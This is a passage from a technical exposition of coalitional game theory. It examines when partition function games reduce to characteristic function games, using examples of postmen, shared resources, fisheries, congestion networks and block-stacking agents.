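Now suppose nonmembers' actions do matter to $S$, but the actions that matter are the same in every coalition structure that contains $S$. Call these actions $b$. In each structure $S$ makes its best reply to $b$, so

$$w(S; P) = \max_{a_S} u_S(a_S, b).$$

The structure $P$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the value is the same for every $P$. Independence is the special case in which no action by nonmembers affects that value.

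This condition holds when an agent's best action on its own is also best for any coalition of nonmembers it might join. In the loading yard, loading in the morning gains a firm 6 and, in a coalition of $k$ firms, reduces its partners' total payoff by $2(k-1)$. With three firms in the yard, at most two nonmembers can merge, and merging doesn't change their behaviour because the loss of 2 is smaller than the gain of 6.

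The result depends on the number of firms. With six firms in the yard on the same terms, a firm whose five rivals are separate earns $12 - 10 = 2$. If the five merge, each morning loading gains the new company 6 but costs its other four sites 8 in total, so all five sites move to the night shift. The outsider then earns 12. A CFG that was exact for three firms would be badly wrong for six, even though only the number of firms has changed. A small trial is therefore weak evidence for using a CFG at full scale.

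### No externalities from mergers

The weakest condition depends only on the values in the PFG, not on the actions that produce them. A PFG reduces to a CFG exactly when no merger of two coalitions changes the value of a third.

One direction is immediate. If each coalition has the same value in every structure, a merger elsewhere cannot change it.

For the other direction, take a coalition $S$ and any structure $P$ that contains it. Start from the structure in which every nonmember is alone, and build the other coalitions in $P$ by merging two at a time. Each merger leaves the value of $S$ unchanged, so $w(S; P)$ equals the value of $S$ when all the nonmembers are alone. This holds for every $P$, so $S$ has a single value, which can serve as $v(S)$.

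The argument also covers structures that mergers alone can't turn into one another. For example, agents 2 to 5 could go from $\{2,3\}, \{4,5\}$ to $\{2,4\}, \{3,5\}$ by splitting both pairs and then forming the new ones. A split is a merger in reverse, so if mergers have no effect on agent 1, splits have none either.

Comparing gamma with delta is a complete test for three agents but not for four. Suppose agent 1 is worth 1 when the other three are all separate or all together, but 0 when only agents 2 and 4 have merged. Gamma and delta both give 1, so comparing them does not reveal that agent 1's value depends on how the others are grouped. A full check for four agents takes 22 equalities. Each of the four single agents appears in five structures and needs four equalities, and each of the six pairs appears in two structures and needs one.

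*The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (Shubik, 1984) provides another way to state the test, using two CFGs derived from any PFG. One gives each coalition its highest value over all the structures that contain it, and the other gives it its lowest. The PFG reduces to a CFG exactly when the two agree. In the resource game from the previous section, a single agent's value is 16 in the first and 9 in the second, so that game does not reduce to a CFG.

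The price competition example from the previous section shows that mergers can have zero externalities even when nonmembers change their behaviour. When firms 1 and 2 merge, they raise the price from 4 to 6. Firm 3, whose unit cost is 6, can at best break even at that price, so it earns 0 before and after the merger. The values of firm 1 alone and firm 2 alone also do not depend on how the other firms are grouped, so the CFG is exact.

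The simple model is exact here only because it leaves out the customers. Their surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 50 to 32 when firms 1 and 2 merge. If the customers counted as an agent, the merger would impose an externality of −18 on them. Whether a CFG is exact therefore depends on whose payoffs the modeller includes.

### Task oriented domains

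Some problems satisfy independence because of how they are built. In *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* (1994), Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied coalitions in what they call task oriented domains. Such a domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function $c$, where $c(X)$ is the cost to a single agent of doing every task in a finite set $X$. Adding tasks never lowers the cost, and the empty set has cost zero. Each agent $i$ begins with a fixed set $T_i$ of tasks that it must get done. In the classic example, the agents are postmen who start at the post office, deliver letters to addresses on a map and return.

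Members of a coalition can hand tasks to each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein concentrate on domains where the cost is subadditive, meaning that doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

$$c(X \cup Y) \le c(X) + c(Y).$$

This is true of the postmen, since one postman can always make the first round and then the second. The cheapest plan for a coalition is then to give all its tasks to one agent. The coalition's value is what this saves, which is the members' stand-alone costs minus the cost of their pooled tasks:

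$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c(T_i) - c\Big(\bigcup_{i \in S} T_i\Big).$$

The game is always superadditive. If two separate coalitions have pooled tasks $X$ and $Y$, merging the coalitions adds $c(X) + c(Y) - c(X \cup Y)$ to their total value. This amount is never negative because $c$ is subadditive.

The formula leaves out nonmembers because they can't change the tasks or the costs. The tasks are fixed because the agents' goals are fixed. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, contrast this with work by Katia Sycara in which agents try to persuade each other to change their goals. The costs are fixed because $c$ depends only on the set of tasks. For example, one postman's round can't slow down another's, and there are always enough bicycles. The model also ignores any benefit from a nonmember who happens to do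 a task that a member needs done.

The simple model depends heavily on these assumptions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein say that the CFG applies directly to task oriented domains but does not necessarily do so in the Tileworld, a grid on which agents push tiles into holes.

Value in a task oriented domain is saved effort rather than money, so transferable utility needs some justification. Zlotkin and Rosenschein justify it with a lottery whose loser does all the tasks. Changing the odds moves expected savings smoothly from one agent to another, but no agent can save more than the effort it would spend working alone.

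### The three postmen

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example with three postmen, each with letters for two addresses. Each can deliver its own letters at a cost of 4. Delivering the letters of any two postmen costs 5, and delivering all the letters costs 8. The values are

$$v(\{i\}) = 4 - 4 = 0, \qquad v(\{i,j\}) = 8 - 5 = 3, \qquad v(N) = 12 - 8 = 4.$$

There are no externalities in the postmen example. If postmen 1 and 2 form a coalition, postman 3 misses a chance to save, but it still delivers its own letters at a cost of 4, as before.

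The core is nevertheless empty. For a division $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ to be in the core, each pair must get at least 3:

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 3, \qquad x_1 + x_3 \ge 3, \qquad x_2 + x_3 \ge 3.$$

Adding these up counts each postman twice, so $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) \ge 9$, and the three together need at least 4.5 but have only 4.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein follow the bargaining for a few rounds. Suppose the postmen start with the division (1, 1, 2). Postmen 1 and 2 can leave and take 1.5 each. Postman 3, now with nothing, offers postman 2 a saving of 2 to switch partners, which gives (0, 2, 1). Postman 1 then points out that all three would gain by reuniting and sharing the extra 1 equally, for savings of 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3. But postmen 1 and 3 now save only 5/3 between them but could save 3 as a pair, so the bargaining goes on.

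So an unstable grand coalition is not evidence of externalities. The instability here comes from the shape of the cost function. A second postman's letters add only 1 to the first one's round, while a third postman's letters add 3. Once two postmen have formed a pair, they have little reason to let the third in, even though the grand coalition has the highest total value.

The problem disappears when the roads form a tree, with no loops. A postman's round then covers each road it needs twice, once going out and once coming back. As the round grows, it covers more of the roads that a given set of letters requires, so the extra distance needed to deliver them never increases. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call such domains concave. Lloyd Shapley had proved that the Shapley value is in the core of the games these domains produce.

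The same formula appears in the study of cost sharing. *Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) describes three towns, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Separate plants cost 20, 30 and 50 million dollars, respectively. A joint plant costs 40 million for E and W, 60 million for E and S, 80 million for W and S, and 80 million for all three. The savings are therefore 10, 10 and 0 million for the pairs, in that order, and 20 million for the grand coalition. The core of this game includes the division that gives 10 million to E and 5 million each to W and S. The values are exact as long as one plant does not affect the cost of another. If a plant discharged waste upstream of the next town's intake, the formula could still be applied, but its values would be wrong.

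### Games that a characteristic function represents adequately

Shubik and Shapley proposed the name "c-game" for any game or strategic situation that its characteristic function represents adequately. A game can fail to qualify because worst-case values leave out what an agent loses by carrying out a threat. In a two-player example of Shubik's, the characteristic function gives both players the same value because each can hold the other to 0, but player 1 loses 1,000 by doing so while player 2 earns 10.

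According to Shubik, it is clear how to calculate $v(S)$ in c-games, where interests are either independent or completely opposed. *The extended and generalized Shapley value* (McQuillin, 2008) later formally defined a c-game as a partition function game where $w(S; P) = v(S)$ for every structure $P$ that contains $S$, which is equivalent to having no externalities from mergers. The two definitions agree when interests are independent, but they differ for most games of complete opposition.

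| Type of game | Independence | Constant behaviour | No externalities from mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coalitions that can only ignore one another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant-sum, two agents, payoffs that vary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constant-sum, three or more agents, some merger pays | No | No | No |

In pure exchange, each trader starts with a bundle of goods and the members of a coalition trade among themselves. Kalai defines the coalition's value as the highest total utility they can reach by redistributing what they own:

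$$v(S) = \max \sum_{i \in S} u_i(\omega_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i = \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i^0,$$

where $\omega_i^0$ is trader $i$'s initial bundle and $\omega_i$ its final one. Only the members' goods and tastes appear, so independence holds. Shubik writes that a coalition of traders has "no threat beyond not trading".

Even when outsiders can't change how much a coalition earns, they can affect how its members divide it. Suppose trader 1 owns a left glove, traders 2 and 3 each own a right glove, and a matched pair is worth 1 while a single glove is worth nothing. Traders 1 and 2 can earn 1 together whatever trader 3 does. But trader 3 would accept almost any price for its glove, and trader 1 gets everything in the only core division.

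Independence also requires each trader to care only about its own bundle. Suppose a seller offers a patent that is worth 10 to either of two competing firms and costs the other firm 3 in lost business. Firm 1's value is 0 if nobody trades, but −3 if the seller and firm 2 form a coalition and trade the patent. The game is therefore not a c-game, even though it is still an exchange of goods.

Shapley and Shubik proved that exchange economies with continuous, concave monetary utility functions produce exactly those games in which the game and all its subgames have a core. (A subgame is the game restricted to one coalition and the smaller coalitions within it.) Independence does not guarantee this property. The three-postmen game satisfies independence, as these economies do, but it lacks the property, so no such economy could produce it.

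Coalitions can only ignore one another wherever the worst a nonmember can do is refuse to cooperate, which includes more than trade. A refusal doesn't reduce $v(S)$, because $v(S)$ already excludes help from outside the coalition. Task oriented domains meet this condition, as do some voting games. In Kalai's parliament, for example, three parties have 12, 38 and 49 seats and a law needs 50 votes, so any two parties can pass one whatever the third does. If the winners simply divide a prize, a party on its own gets 0 however the others are grouped. But if the winners can tax the loser, a party on its own does worse when the other two unite, and the CFG is no longer exact.

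Shubik says that when interests are independent or completely opposed, $v$ also coincides with Harsanyi's measure, which takes the cost of threats into account. With transferable utility, this measure is

$$h(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(N) + d(S)\big],$$

where $d(S)$ is the largest lead over the nonmembers that $S$ can guarantee. The claim is correct for complete opposition but not, in general, for independent interests. A single postman trails the other two by 3, so its $h$ is 1/2, while its $v$ is 0. A pair has an $h$ of 3.5 and a $v$ of 3. The two functions do always give the same Shapley value when interests are independent, which here is 4/3 each, so the error does no harm to anyone who only wants the Shapley value.

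### Constant-sum games with three or more coalitions

In a constant-sum game, the agents' payoffs add up to the same total $C$ whatever they do. With two agents, there are no other coalitions to merge, so mergers cannot create externalities. With more agents, a coalition that faces all the others united is like one player in a two-player game, and the minimax theorem gives it a definite value. Alpha, beta and delta all give this value. But the coalition may earn a different amount when its opponents are divided.

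Suppose three shops share 12 customers, 4 each. Shop 1 can run a campaign against shop 2, shop 2 against shop 3, and shop 3 against shop 1. Each campaign takes two customers from its target and sends one to the campaigner and one to the third shop. If the shops are separate, each runs its campaign because it gains a customer by doing so, and each ends up with 4. If shops 2 and 3 merge, they drop shop 2's campaign against shop 3, because it would send a customer to shop 1, but keep shop 3's campaign against shop 1. Shop 1 then has 3 customers and the merged company has 9, so the merger imposes an externality of −1 on shop 1.

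In fact no constant-sum game with three or more agents can have an exact CFG if any merger pays. Let $S$ and $T$ be two separate coalitions and $R$ the coalition of everyone else. If each coalition has one value in every structure, then

$$v(S) + v(T) + v(R) = C = v(S \cup T) + v(R),$$

and so $v(S \cup T) = v(S) + v(T)$. If $R$ is empty, $S$ and $T$ together simply have the total $C$ before and after merging. Either way they gain nothing.

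The traditional treatment of constant-sum games is still reasonable. A coalition facing divided opponents earns at least the amount it can guarantee, so the opponents' total is at most what they would get by uniting. They therefore have good reason to unite, or at least no reason not to. For example, the two rival shops have 8 customers between them when separate and 9 after merging. The characteristic function is therefore a sound forecast of a contest between two sides, but not a sound way to value structures with three or more coalitions. When all three shops are separate, it gives each of them 3 customers, or 9 in total, although together they would serve all 12.

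## What happens when coalitions draw on a shared resource?

Sandholm and colleagues noted that nonmembers who use a shared resource impose a negative externality on a coalition by leaving it less of the resource or raising its costs.

The externality from mergers depends on something else as well, namely how merging changes what the nonmembers use. Let $R$ be the total that the nonmembers of $S$ take once everyone has adjusted, and let $V(R)$ be the most that $S$ can then earn. If a merger among nonmembers changes their use from $R$ to $R'$, the externality on $S$ is

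$$\varepsilon = V(R') - V(R).$$

Because $V$ never rises with $R$, the externality can be positive only if the nonmembers use less after merging, and negative only if they use more.

### Merged agents may use less or more

In the three-agent resource game, the outsider's value is $V(R) = (12 - R)^2/4$, where $R is the other two agents' combined draw, so every unit they draw lowers the outsider's value. If those two agents merge, they take into account the harm they do to each other and cut their combined draw from 6 to 4, which raises the outsider's value from 9 to 16.

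When coalitions draw on a shared resource, a merger can lower an outsider's value, as in this invented example. Three agents share a computing cluster with a capacity of 10 units, and each unit an agent uses earns it 1. A single agent has enough work for 3 units, while a merged pair has enough for 8 because combining their data makes larger jobs worthwhile. The grand coalition can use all 10. The cluster serves larger coalitions first. Three separate agents use 9 units and leave one idle. If two of them merge, they take 8 and leave only 2 for the outsider, whose value falls from 3 to 2.

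The outsider's value is $V(R) = \min(3, 10 - R)$, where $R$ is the number of units the others take. It stays at 3 until $R$ exceeds 7. The merger raises $R$ from 6 to 8, so the outsider's value falls from 3 to 2, an externality of −1. If the outsider could rent the missing unit elsewhere for 0.4, it would lose only 0.4.

Merging gives agents a reason to use less of a shared resource, but it may also let them use more. A modeller can't tell which effect is larger just from knowing that the resource is shared.

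### Spare capacity

With a capacity of 12, the merged pair can take its 8 units and the outsider its 3, so the merger has no externality. In fact 11 would be enough. More generally, let $d(T)$ be the amount that coalition $T$ would use if capacity were unlimited, and let $C$ be the actual capacity. Mergers have no externalities if

$$\sum_{T \in P} d(T) \le C \quad \text{for every coalition structure } P \text{ with at least two coalitions},$$

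provided that use within the capacity does not slow anyone down. Every coalition then gets all it wants in every structure.

Checking this condition only for the agents as they are now can miss shortages that appear when agents merge. The 10-unit cluster has a spare unit when all the agents are separate, but it is one unit short as soon as two merge. If merging never reduces the total amount that agents want, checking the structures with exactly two coalitions is enough. For ten agents, that means checking 511 of the 115,975 coalition structures.

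Spare capacity is sufficient but not necessary, because the effect of a shortage depends on who bears it.

| Capacity and rule | Three separate agents | Pair and outsider | Externality on outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, pair served first | 3, 3, 3 | 8, 2 | −1 |
| 10, shared in proportion to demand | 3, 3, 3 | 7.27, 2.73 | −0.27 |
| 10, outsider served first | 3, 3, 3 | 7, 3 | 0 |
| 12, any order | 3, 3, 3 | 8, 3 | 0 |

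If the cluster serves single agents first, the CFG that assigns 3 to each agent, 7 to each pair and 10 to the grand coalition is exact, even though a pair and an outsider together use all of the cluster's capacity.

Spare capacity also doesn't guarantee independence, because the condition assumes that no coalition takes more than it needs. An agent that filled the 12-unit cluster with pointless jobs could still reduce everyone else's payoff.

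### When is the externality negative?

Rahwan and colleagues classify systems with shared resources as having negative externalities, on the assumption that merging coalitions increases resource use. The cluster fits this assumption, but the resource game and the loading yard with the better night shift do not.

Their list of examples has a similar problem. It puts cartels in the positive class and collusion in oligopolies in the negative class, although a cartel is a form of collusion. Both labels can be right, because firms that collude to restrict output help their rivals, while firms that cooperate on a new technology may take customers from their rivals.

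The error matters because their algorithm for finding the best coalition structure relies on the sign of the externalities. If externalities are negative, a coalition's value is highest when all the nonmembers are separate. In the resource game, this rule would cap a single agent's value at 9, although the agent can earn 16. The algorithm could then discard structures it should keep.

A fixed stock that goes to the strongest coalition does fit the negative class. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, describe a contest in which the largest coalition wins the whole stock and coalitions tied for largest share it equally. With 12 units and three separate agents, each gets 4. If two merge, they get all 12 and the outsider gets nothing. A merger in this contest can never help an outsider, because it can only create a new rival for first place or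 strengthen an existing one.

### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use and that each person's use depletes, such as a fishery. Funaki and Yamato (1999), in *The core of an economy with a common pool resource*, model $n$ identical fishermen on a lake. Fisherman $j$ puts in $x_j$ units of labour, and the total labour $X$ produces a catch of $f(X)$. The catch rises with labour, but each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before. The fishermen receive shares of the catch in proportion to their labour. A fish sells for 1 and a unit of labour costs $q$, so fisherman $j$ earns

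$$\frac{x_j}{X} f(X) - q x_j.$$

The resource game has this form over the relevant range, with $f(X) = 24X - X^2$ and $q = 12$.

Funaki and Yamato prove that every coalition structure has exactly one equilibrium. If there are $k$ coalitions, they all use the same amount of labour, whatever their size, and the total satisfies

$$\frac{1}{k} f'(X) + \frac{k-1}{k} \cdot \frac{f(X)}{X} = q.$$

The left-hand side is a weighted average of $f'(X)$, the amount one more unit of labour adds to the total catch, and $f(X)/X$, the average catch per unit of labour. A very small user would receive the average for an extra unit of labour. The average is higher than $f'(X)$ because part of what the extra unit catches would otherwise have been caught by others. When there is only one coalition, it considers only $f'(X)$, which is efficient. As the number of coalitions grows, the average gets more weight and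 the lake becomes more overfished.

Fewer coalitions therefore mean less labour, a higher total income and a higher income for every coalition that took no part in the merger. The last result means that mergers have positive externalities for every catch function that satisfies the assumptions. Funaki and Yamato use the term "a negative externality" for the effect of one fisherman's labour on the others. Abe and Funaki later reversed the positive and negative labels for mergers. They say a game has nonpositive externalities if its values fall as the number of coalitions rises, but a merger in such a game reduces the number of coalitions and so never harms outsiders. Their formulas for the highest and lowest values are still correct.

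Whether the fishermen can all agree to cooperate depends on how a departing coalition expects the others to respond. The worst case for the coalition is that the others all separate, which is the gamma assumption. Funaki and Yamato prove that under this assumption the core always contains an equal split, so it is never empty. A coalition of $s$ fishermen that leaves would be one of $n - s + 1$ coalitions and would get $1/(n-s+1)$ of the total income. If it stays, an equal split gives it $s/n$ of a larger total, and this share is at least as large.

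The best case is that the remaining fishermen stay together, which is the delta assumption. With four or more fishermen, the core is then always empty, because a single fisherman who leaves gets half the total income when two coalitions fish the lake, which is more than an equal share of what all of them could earn together. With three fishermen, whether the core is empty depends on the catch function. It is empty for $f(X) = X^{0.5}$ but not for $f(X) = X^{0.2}$.

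In *A Note on Funaki and Yamato's Tragedy of the Commons*, Kóczy (2002) objects that both expectations are extreme. He assumes instead that the remaining fishermen will settle on an outcome that is stable among themselves, if there is one. In his main example, four fishermen have the catch function $X^{0.2}$ and a labour cost of 0.5. A fisherman on his own earns 0.056 if the other three are separate, 0.098 if two of them merge and 0.209 if all three do. An equal share of the grand coalition's income is 0.159, so a fisherman gains by leaving only if the other three stay together.

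In this example, the other three fishermen stay together and earn 0.070 each. If one of them also left, the last two would separate, because they would earn 0.056 each apart and only 0.049 each as a pair. The second fisherman to leave would then earn 0.056 as well, so he stays. The first fisherman therefore gets his 0.209, and the grand coalition is unstable. Total labour then rises almost fourfold, from 0.318 to 1.256, although the catch grows by only about 30%.

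Kóczy found no general rule. With the catch function $1 - e^{-X}$, the grand coalition of three fishermen is stable if labour costs less than 0.213; with four fishermen, the threshold is 0.475. With another family of functions, cooperation is stable only when labour is expensive enough. He calculated these results numerically, and only for small groups because larger games took too much computation.

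Abe and Funaki consider a third expectation, that nonmembers stay in their current groups when a coalition leaves. They state that no coalition structure is then stable in any common-pool game with three or more agents. This is true for four or more agents but not always for three. In this model values depend on the number of coalitions, not the number of fishermen, so Kóczy's figures also apply to a lake with three. An equal share of the grand coalition's income is then 0.212, while a fisherman who leaves gets 0.209, since the other two stay together. Leaving doesn't benefit any pair either, so the grand coalition is stable.

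### Congestion games

In a congestion game, players choose among resources such as roads or machines, and the cost of using each one rises with the traffic on it. Theoretical results show that the externalities are positive on the simplest networks, although Rahwan and colleagues cite these games as a case where shared resources cause negative externalities.

*Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) studies commuters who travel between the same two points by parallel routes, each with a negligible effect on traffic. Some form coalitions, each with a coordinator who assigns routes to minimise the members' total cost. If the cost of each route rises with traffic at a constant or increasing rate, coalitions lower the cost for everyone. Outsiders gain the most, since their cost is lower than the average in any coalition. A coordinator sends some members by slower routes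 to relieve the faster ones, while outsiders keep using the fastest route.

That comparison is with a network that has no coalitions. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) covers any merger, but only on networks with two routes. It proves that when one player divides its traffic among several independent agents, no other player's cost falls. It follows that a merger never raises an outsider's cost.

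Wan's example has a total of 1 unit of traffic and two routes. With traffic $t$, a unit costs $t + 10$ on the first route and $10t + 1$ on the second. Suppose that two small carriers have 1/4 of the traffic each and a large one has 1/2. The small carriers pay 4.12 between them and the large one pays 4.59. If the small carriers merge, they move more of their traffic to the first route, from about 0.05 to 0.18, and free up space on the second. The large carrier's cost drops to 4.23. The merged carriers also pay 4.23, which is more than before. (Wan gives this last cost as 4.14, but the traffic flows in the paper produce 4.23.)

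On other networks, a merger that relieves one road can crowd another. Suppose that firm 1 must use road A, firm 3 must use road B, and firm 2 can use either. Each has one lorry. With $n$ lorries on a road, the cost per lorry is $3n$ on road A and $3 + 2n$ on road B. When the firms are separate, firm 2 chooses road A, where its cost is 6 instead of 7. If firms 1 and 2 merge, their total cost is 12 with both lorries on road A and 10 with one on each road, so they move firm 2's lorry to road B. Firm 3's cost then rises from 5 to 7 because it must share road B.

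The effect of coalitions on total delay also depends on the shape of the network. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010), in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, prove that coalitions never increase total delay if all traffic has the same origin and destination and the network consists of links joined end to end or side by side. They note that coalitions can increase it when there are several origins and destinations, even if delay rises linearly with traffic. These results are only indirect evidence about externalities from mergers, because we can't tell from total delay whether members or outsiders bear the increase.

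Spare capacity is harder to define for roads than for the cluster, since on many roads every vehicle slows the others a little. These effects can matter even when traffic is light. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that studies of real networks find little loss from uncoordinated driving in both light and heavy traffic. But it also shows that on some networks with only three links, the loss remains a substantial proportion of total travel time at every level of traffic.

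### Quotas, reserved capacity and fixed prices

A designer who controls the resource can sometimes change the rules so that a CFG becomes exact, for example by giving each agent a fixed quota. If each agent owns a third of the 10-unit cluster, a single agent uses 3 units whatever the others do, and a pair can use 6⅔, so the values no longer depend on the coalition structure. However, this wastes some capacity, since the outsider leaves idle a third of a unit that the pair could have used.

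In coalitional resource games, which Wooldridge and Dunne introduced in 2006, each agent owns an amount of each resource and has a list of goals, any one of which would satisfy it (Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat, 2011, *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games*). A coalition succeeds if its members' pooled resources can achieve a set of goals that satisfies all of them, regardless of what nonmembers do. Rastegari (2025) generalised the model to tasks that agents can complete in part, and showed that the generalised model can encode any game with transferable utility without changing the core.

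Owning the resources it needs is not enough to make a coalition's value independent of outsiders if some other limit applies to everyone. Two coalitions may each own enough fuel, but their plans together may exceed a limit on pollution. Chitnis and colleagues analyse a test for whether every successful plan of one coalition conflicts with every successful plan of the other under a given limit. This test is too weak to justify a CFG, because a negative result shows only that some pair of successful plans is compatible, and the coalitions might choose a different pair.

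When each unit of use harms others, quotas must also be tight enough for the CFG to be exact. In the resource game, suppose each agent may take at most 2. Every agent and every pair then takes its full quota, so a single agent always earns 12, a pair 24 and the grand coalition 36. Nobody gains by merging, because total use is already at the level the grand coalition would choose. If the quota is 3, a merged pair takes 4.5 instead of its full 6, and the outsider's value rises from 9 to 13.5. This externality is present at any quota above 2.4.

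Reserving capacity guarantees a coalition the amount its plan requires, provided the total capacity covers every reservation. In the cluster, reserving 3 units for each single agent gives the exact CFG in which pairs are worth 7. Guaranteeing 8 units to any pair and 3 to the remaining agent would require 11 units. If the cluster has only 10 and accepts bookings in order of arrival, a coalition's value depends on who books first.

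The third approach is to let agents buy what they need at a price that no coalition can change. If a large supplier sells computing at a constant price $p$ per unit, and using $y$ units brings a coalition a benefit of $b_S(y)$, then

$$v(S) = \max_{y \ge 0}\,[\,b_S(y) - py\,],$$

which does not depend on nonmembers. The supplier must be able to serve the total demand in every coalition structure, so this remedy also relies on spare capacity, held by the supplier.

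The price must apply to the resource that causes the externality. In Funaki and Yamato's model, the price of fish and the cost of labour are both fixed, but access to the lake is free, so the externality remains. A fixed fee per unit drawn doesn't remove the externality either. In the resource game, a fee of 4 per unit would make three separate agents draw a total of 6, the efficient amount. But after paying the fee, an agent would still earn 4 if the other two stayed separate and about 7.1 if they merged. The fee corrects overuse when all three agents are separate, but each agent's draw still directly affects the others.

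Prices can also transmit externalities when coalitions are large enough to affect them. In an example from Abe and Funaki, five firms compete on price, a coalition of $s$ firms has a unit cost of $6 - s$, and customers buy $12 - p$ units at price $p$. A coalition of three has the lowest cost, but to win the market it can charge no more than its cheapest rival's cost. If the other two firms are separate, the coalition can charge 5 and earns 14. If they merge, their cost falls to 4, so the coalition can charge only 4 and earns 8.

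## What happens when agents' goals conflict or overlap?

Outsiders can affect a coalition without using up anything it needs. If they change the state of the world while pursuing their own goals, the coalition's plan has to start from a different state.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, illustrate this with a married couple who share one car. On weekdays they both want to drive to work, so if the wife takes the car, the husband has to travel some other way. At the weekend he wants to do carpentry in the garage, and she empties it when she drives to a baseball game. Her taking the car harms him on a weekday but helps him at the weekend because his goal is different.

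A state oriented domain consists of a set of possible world states, a list of agents, a set of joint plans that move the world from one state to another, and a cost for each agent's role in each plan. An encounter adds a starting state $s$ and a goal $G_i$ for each agent, which is the set of final states that agent $i$ would accept. Partly reaching a goal counts as failure. An agent may also assign its goal a worth $w_i$, the highest cost it would accept to reach that goal. Task oriented domains are the special case in which actions have no side effects, so a postman delivering his own letters never also delivers another's.

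These definitions lead to a simple formula for externalities. Let $c(s \to G_i)$ be the lowest cost at which agent $i$ can reach its goal from state $s$ without help. Since the agent would give up if the cost exceeded the worth, its value on its own is

$$V_i(s) = \max\{0,\; w_i - c(s \to G_i)\}.$$

Suppose agent $i$ acts after everyone else. If the others leave the world in state $t'$ when they are separate and in state $t$ when two of them have merged, the externality from the merger is

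$$\varepsilon = V_i(t) - V_i(t').$$

It can be positive only if starting from $t$ has a lower cost for agent $i$ than starting from $t'$, and negative only if the cost is higher. Its magnitude never exceeds $w_i$, because an agent abandons its goal when the cost becomes too high.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein require each goal to be a fixed set of states. This excludes an agent whose aim is to make another agent fail, whatever that other agent wants. When outsiders in these domains do harm, it is normally a side effect of pursuing their own goals, so gamma or delta values suit these domains better than the worst-case alpha value.

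### Cooperative, compromise and conflict encounters

Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify encounters between two agents by whether the agents can agree on a plan and whether they are glad to have met. In a cooperative encounter, some joint plan reaches both goals and leaves each agent better off than it would be alone. In a compromise encounter, both agents would rather be alone, but there is a plan that both prefer to leaving the world as it is. In a conflict encounter, no plan that reaches both goals is acceptable to both agents. In a lopsided encounter, one agent welcomes the meeting and the other only tolerates it.

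The agents can hold a lottery over who takes which role, so a plan does not have to divide the work evenly. An acceptable plan for both goals exists exactly when some joint plan $J$ satisfies two conditions:

$$w_1 + w_2 \ge c(J)_1 + c(J)_2, \qquad \min(w_1, w_2) \ge \min(c(J)_1, c(J)_2).$$

The total work must be worth doing, and the less committed agent must be willing to do at least the smaller role.

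Their examples use stacks of blocks in numbered slots on a table, and count each pickup and each putdown as one step. In the compromise example, a white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2, and two grey blocks are in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 and agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, in both cases without the block touching the table. Acting alone, either agent could reach its goal in 2 steps by putting its block on top of the other's. To satisfy both, they have to put a grey block in each of slots 1 and 2 as a base, so the joint plan takes 8 steps, split into roles of 6 and 2.

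If the goals are worth 3 and 6, the agents have one unit of gain to share. An equal split gives agent 1 the smaller role with probability 7/8, so the agent that values its goal more usually does more of the work. If the goals were worth 3 and 4, their total of 7 would be less than 8, and the agents would be in conflict even with the same blocks.

These labels describe whether a deal is possible, not how one agent's actions affect the other if there is no deal. The third column of the table shows agent 2's cost if agent 1 carries out its own lowest-cost plan first.

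| Encounter | Agent 2's cost from the start | Agent 2's cost after agent 1 finishes | Cheapest plan for both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: the agents want two blocks to trade places | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromise: each wants its block resting on another | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Conflict: white on black in slot 2, or black on white in slot 1 | 2 | 4 | None |
| Conflict: one block in slot 3 or slot 1, but both want a stack reversed | 10 | 2 | None |

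In both the compromise and the first conflict, agent 1 puts the white block on the black one. As a side effect, agent 2 has to move both blocks instead of one, which undoes agent 1's work.

In the last row the goals contradict each other, yet agent 2 gains. Agent 1 reverses the stack, which is most of the work, and agent 2 then only has to move the disputed block. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use this encounter to show that agents in conflict can still cooperate up to a point. If each goal is worth 12, tossing a coin at the outset for the right to proceed gives each agent an expected gain of 1. Reversing the stack together for 2 each and then tossing the coin is better. (They put the gain at 4, but that omits the loser's share of the work. Their own formula gives 3.)

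### A dependent value in the Tileworld

In their 1994 paper on coalitions, Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrated characteristic functions with an example from the Tileworld, a grid where agents push tiles into holes. Agents cannot cross a hole until a tile fills it. Three agents each want a different hole filled, and each would need 7 steps alone. Agents 1 and 2 can fill each other's holes in one step each, which saves 12 steps in total. Agents 1 and 3 can also save 12, agents 2 and 3 can save nothing, and all three together can save 17.

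These values do not depend on the coalition structure, but according to the paper, such independence is not guaranteed in the Tileworld. The paper gives no example of a value that depends on the structure, but one is easy to build.

In one possible grid, a tile has agent 2 immediately to its left and agent 1's hole immediately to its right. Agent 3's hole is immediately above the tile, and agent 3 stands four squares below it. A second tile is just to the right of agent 1's hole, and agent 1 stands five squares to the right of that tile. Agent 2's own hole is far away to the left, with a tile beside it.

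When the agents are separate, agent 3 walks up and pushes the first tile into its hole in 4 steps. Agent 1 walks left and pushes in the second tile in 5 steps. Agent 2 has no reason to touch either tile.

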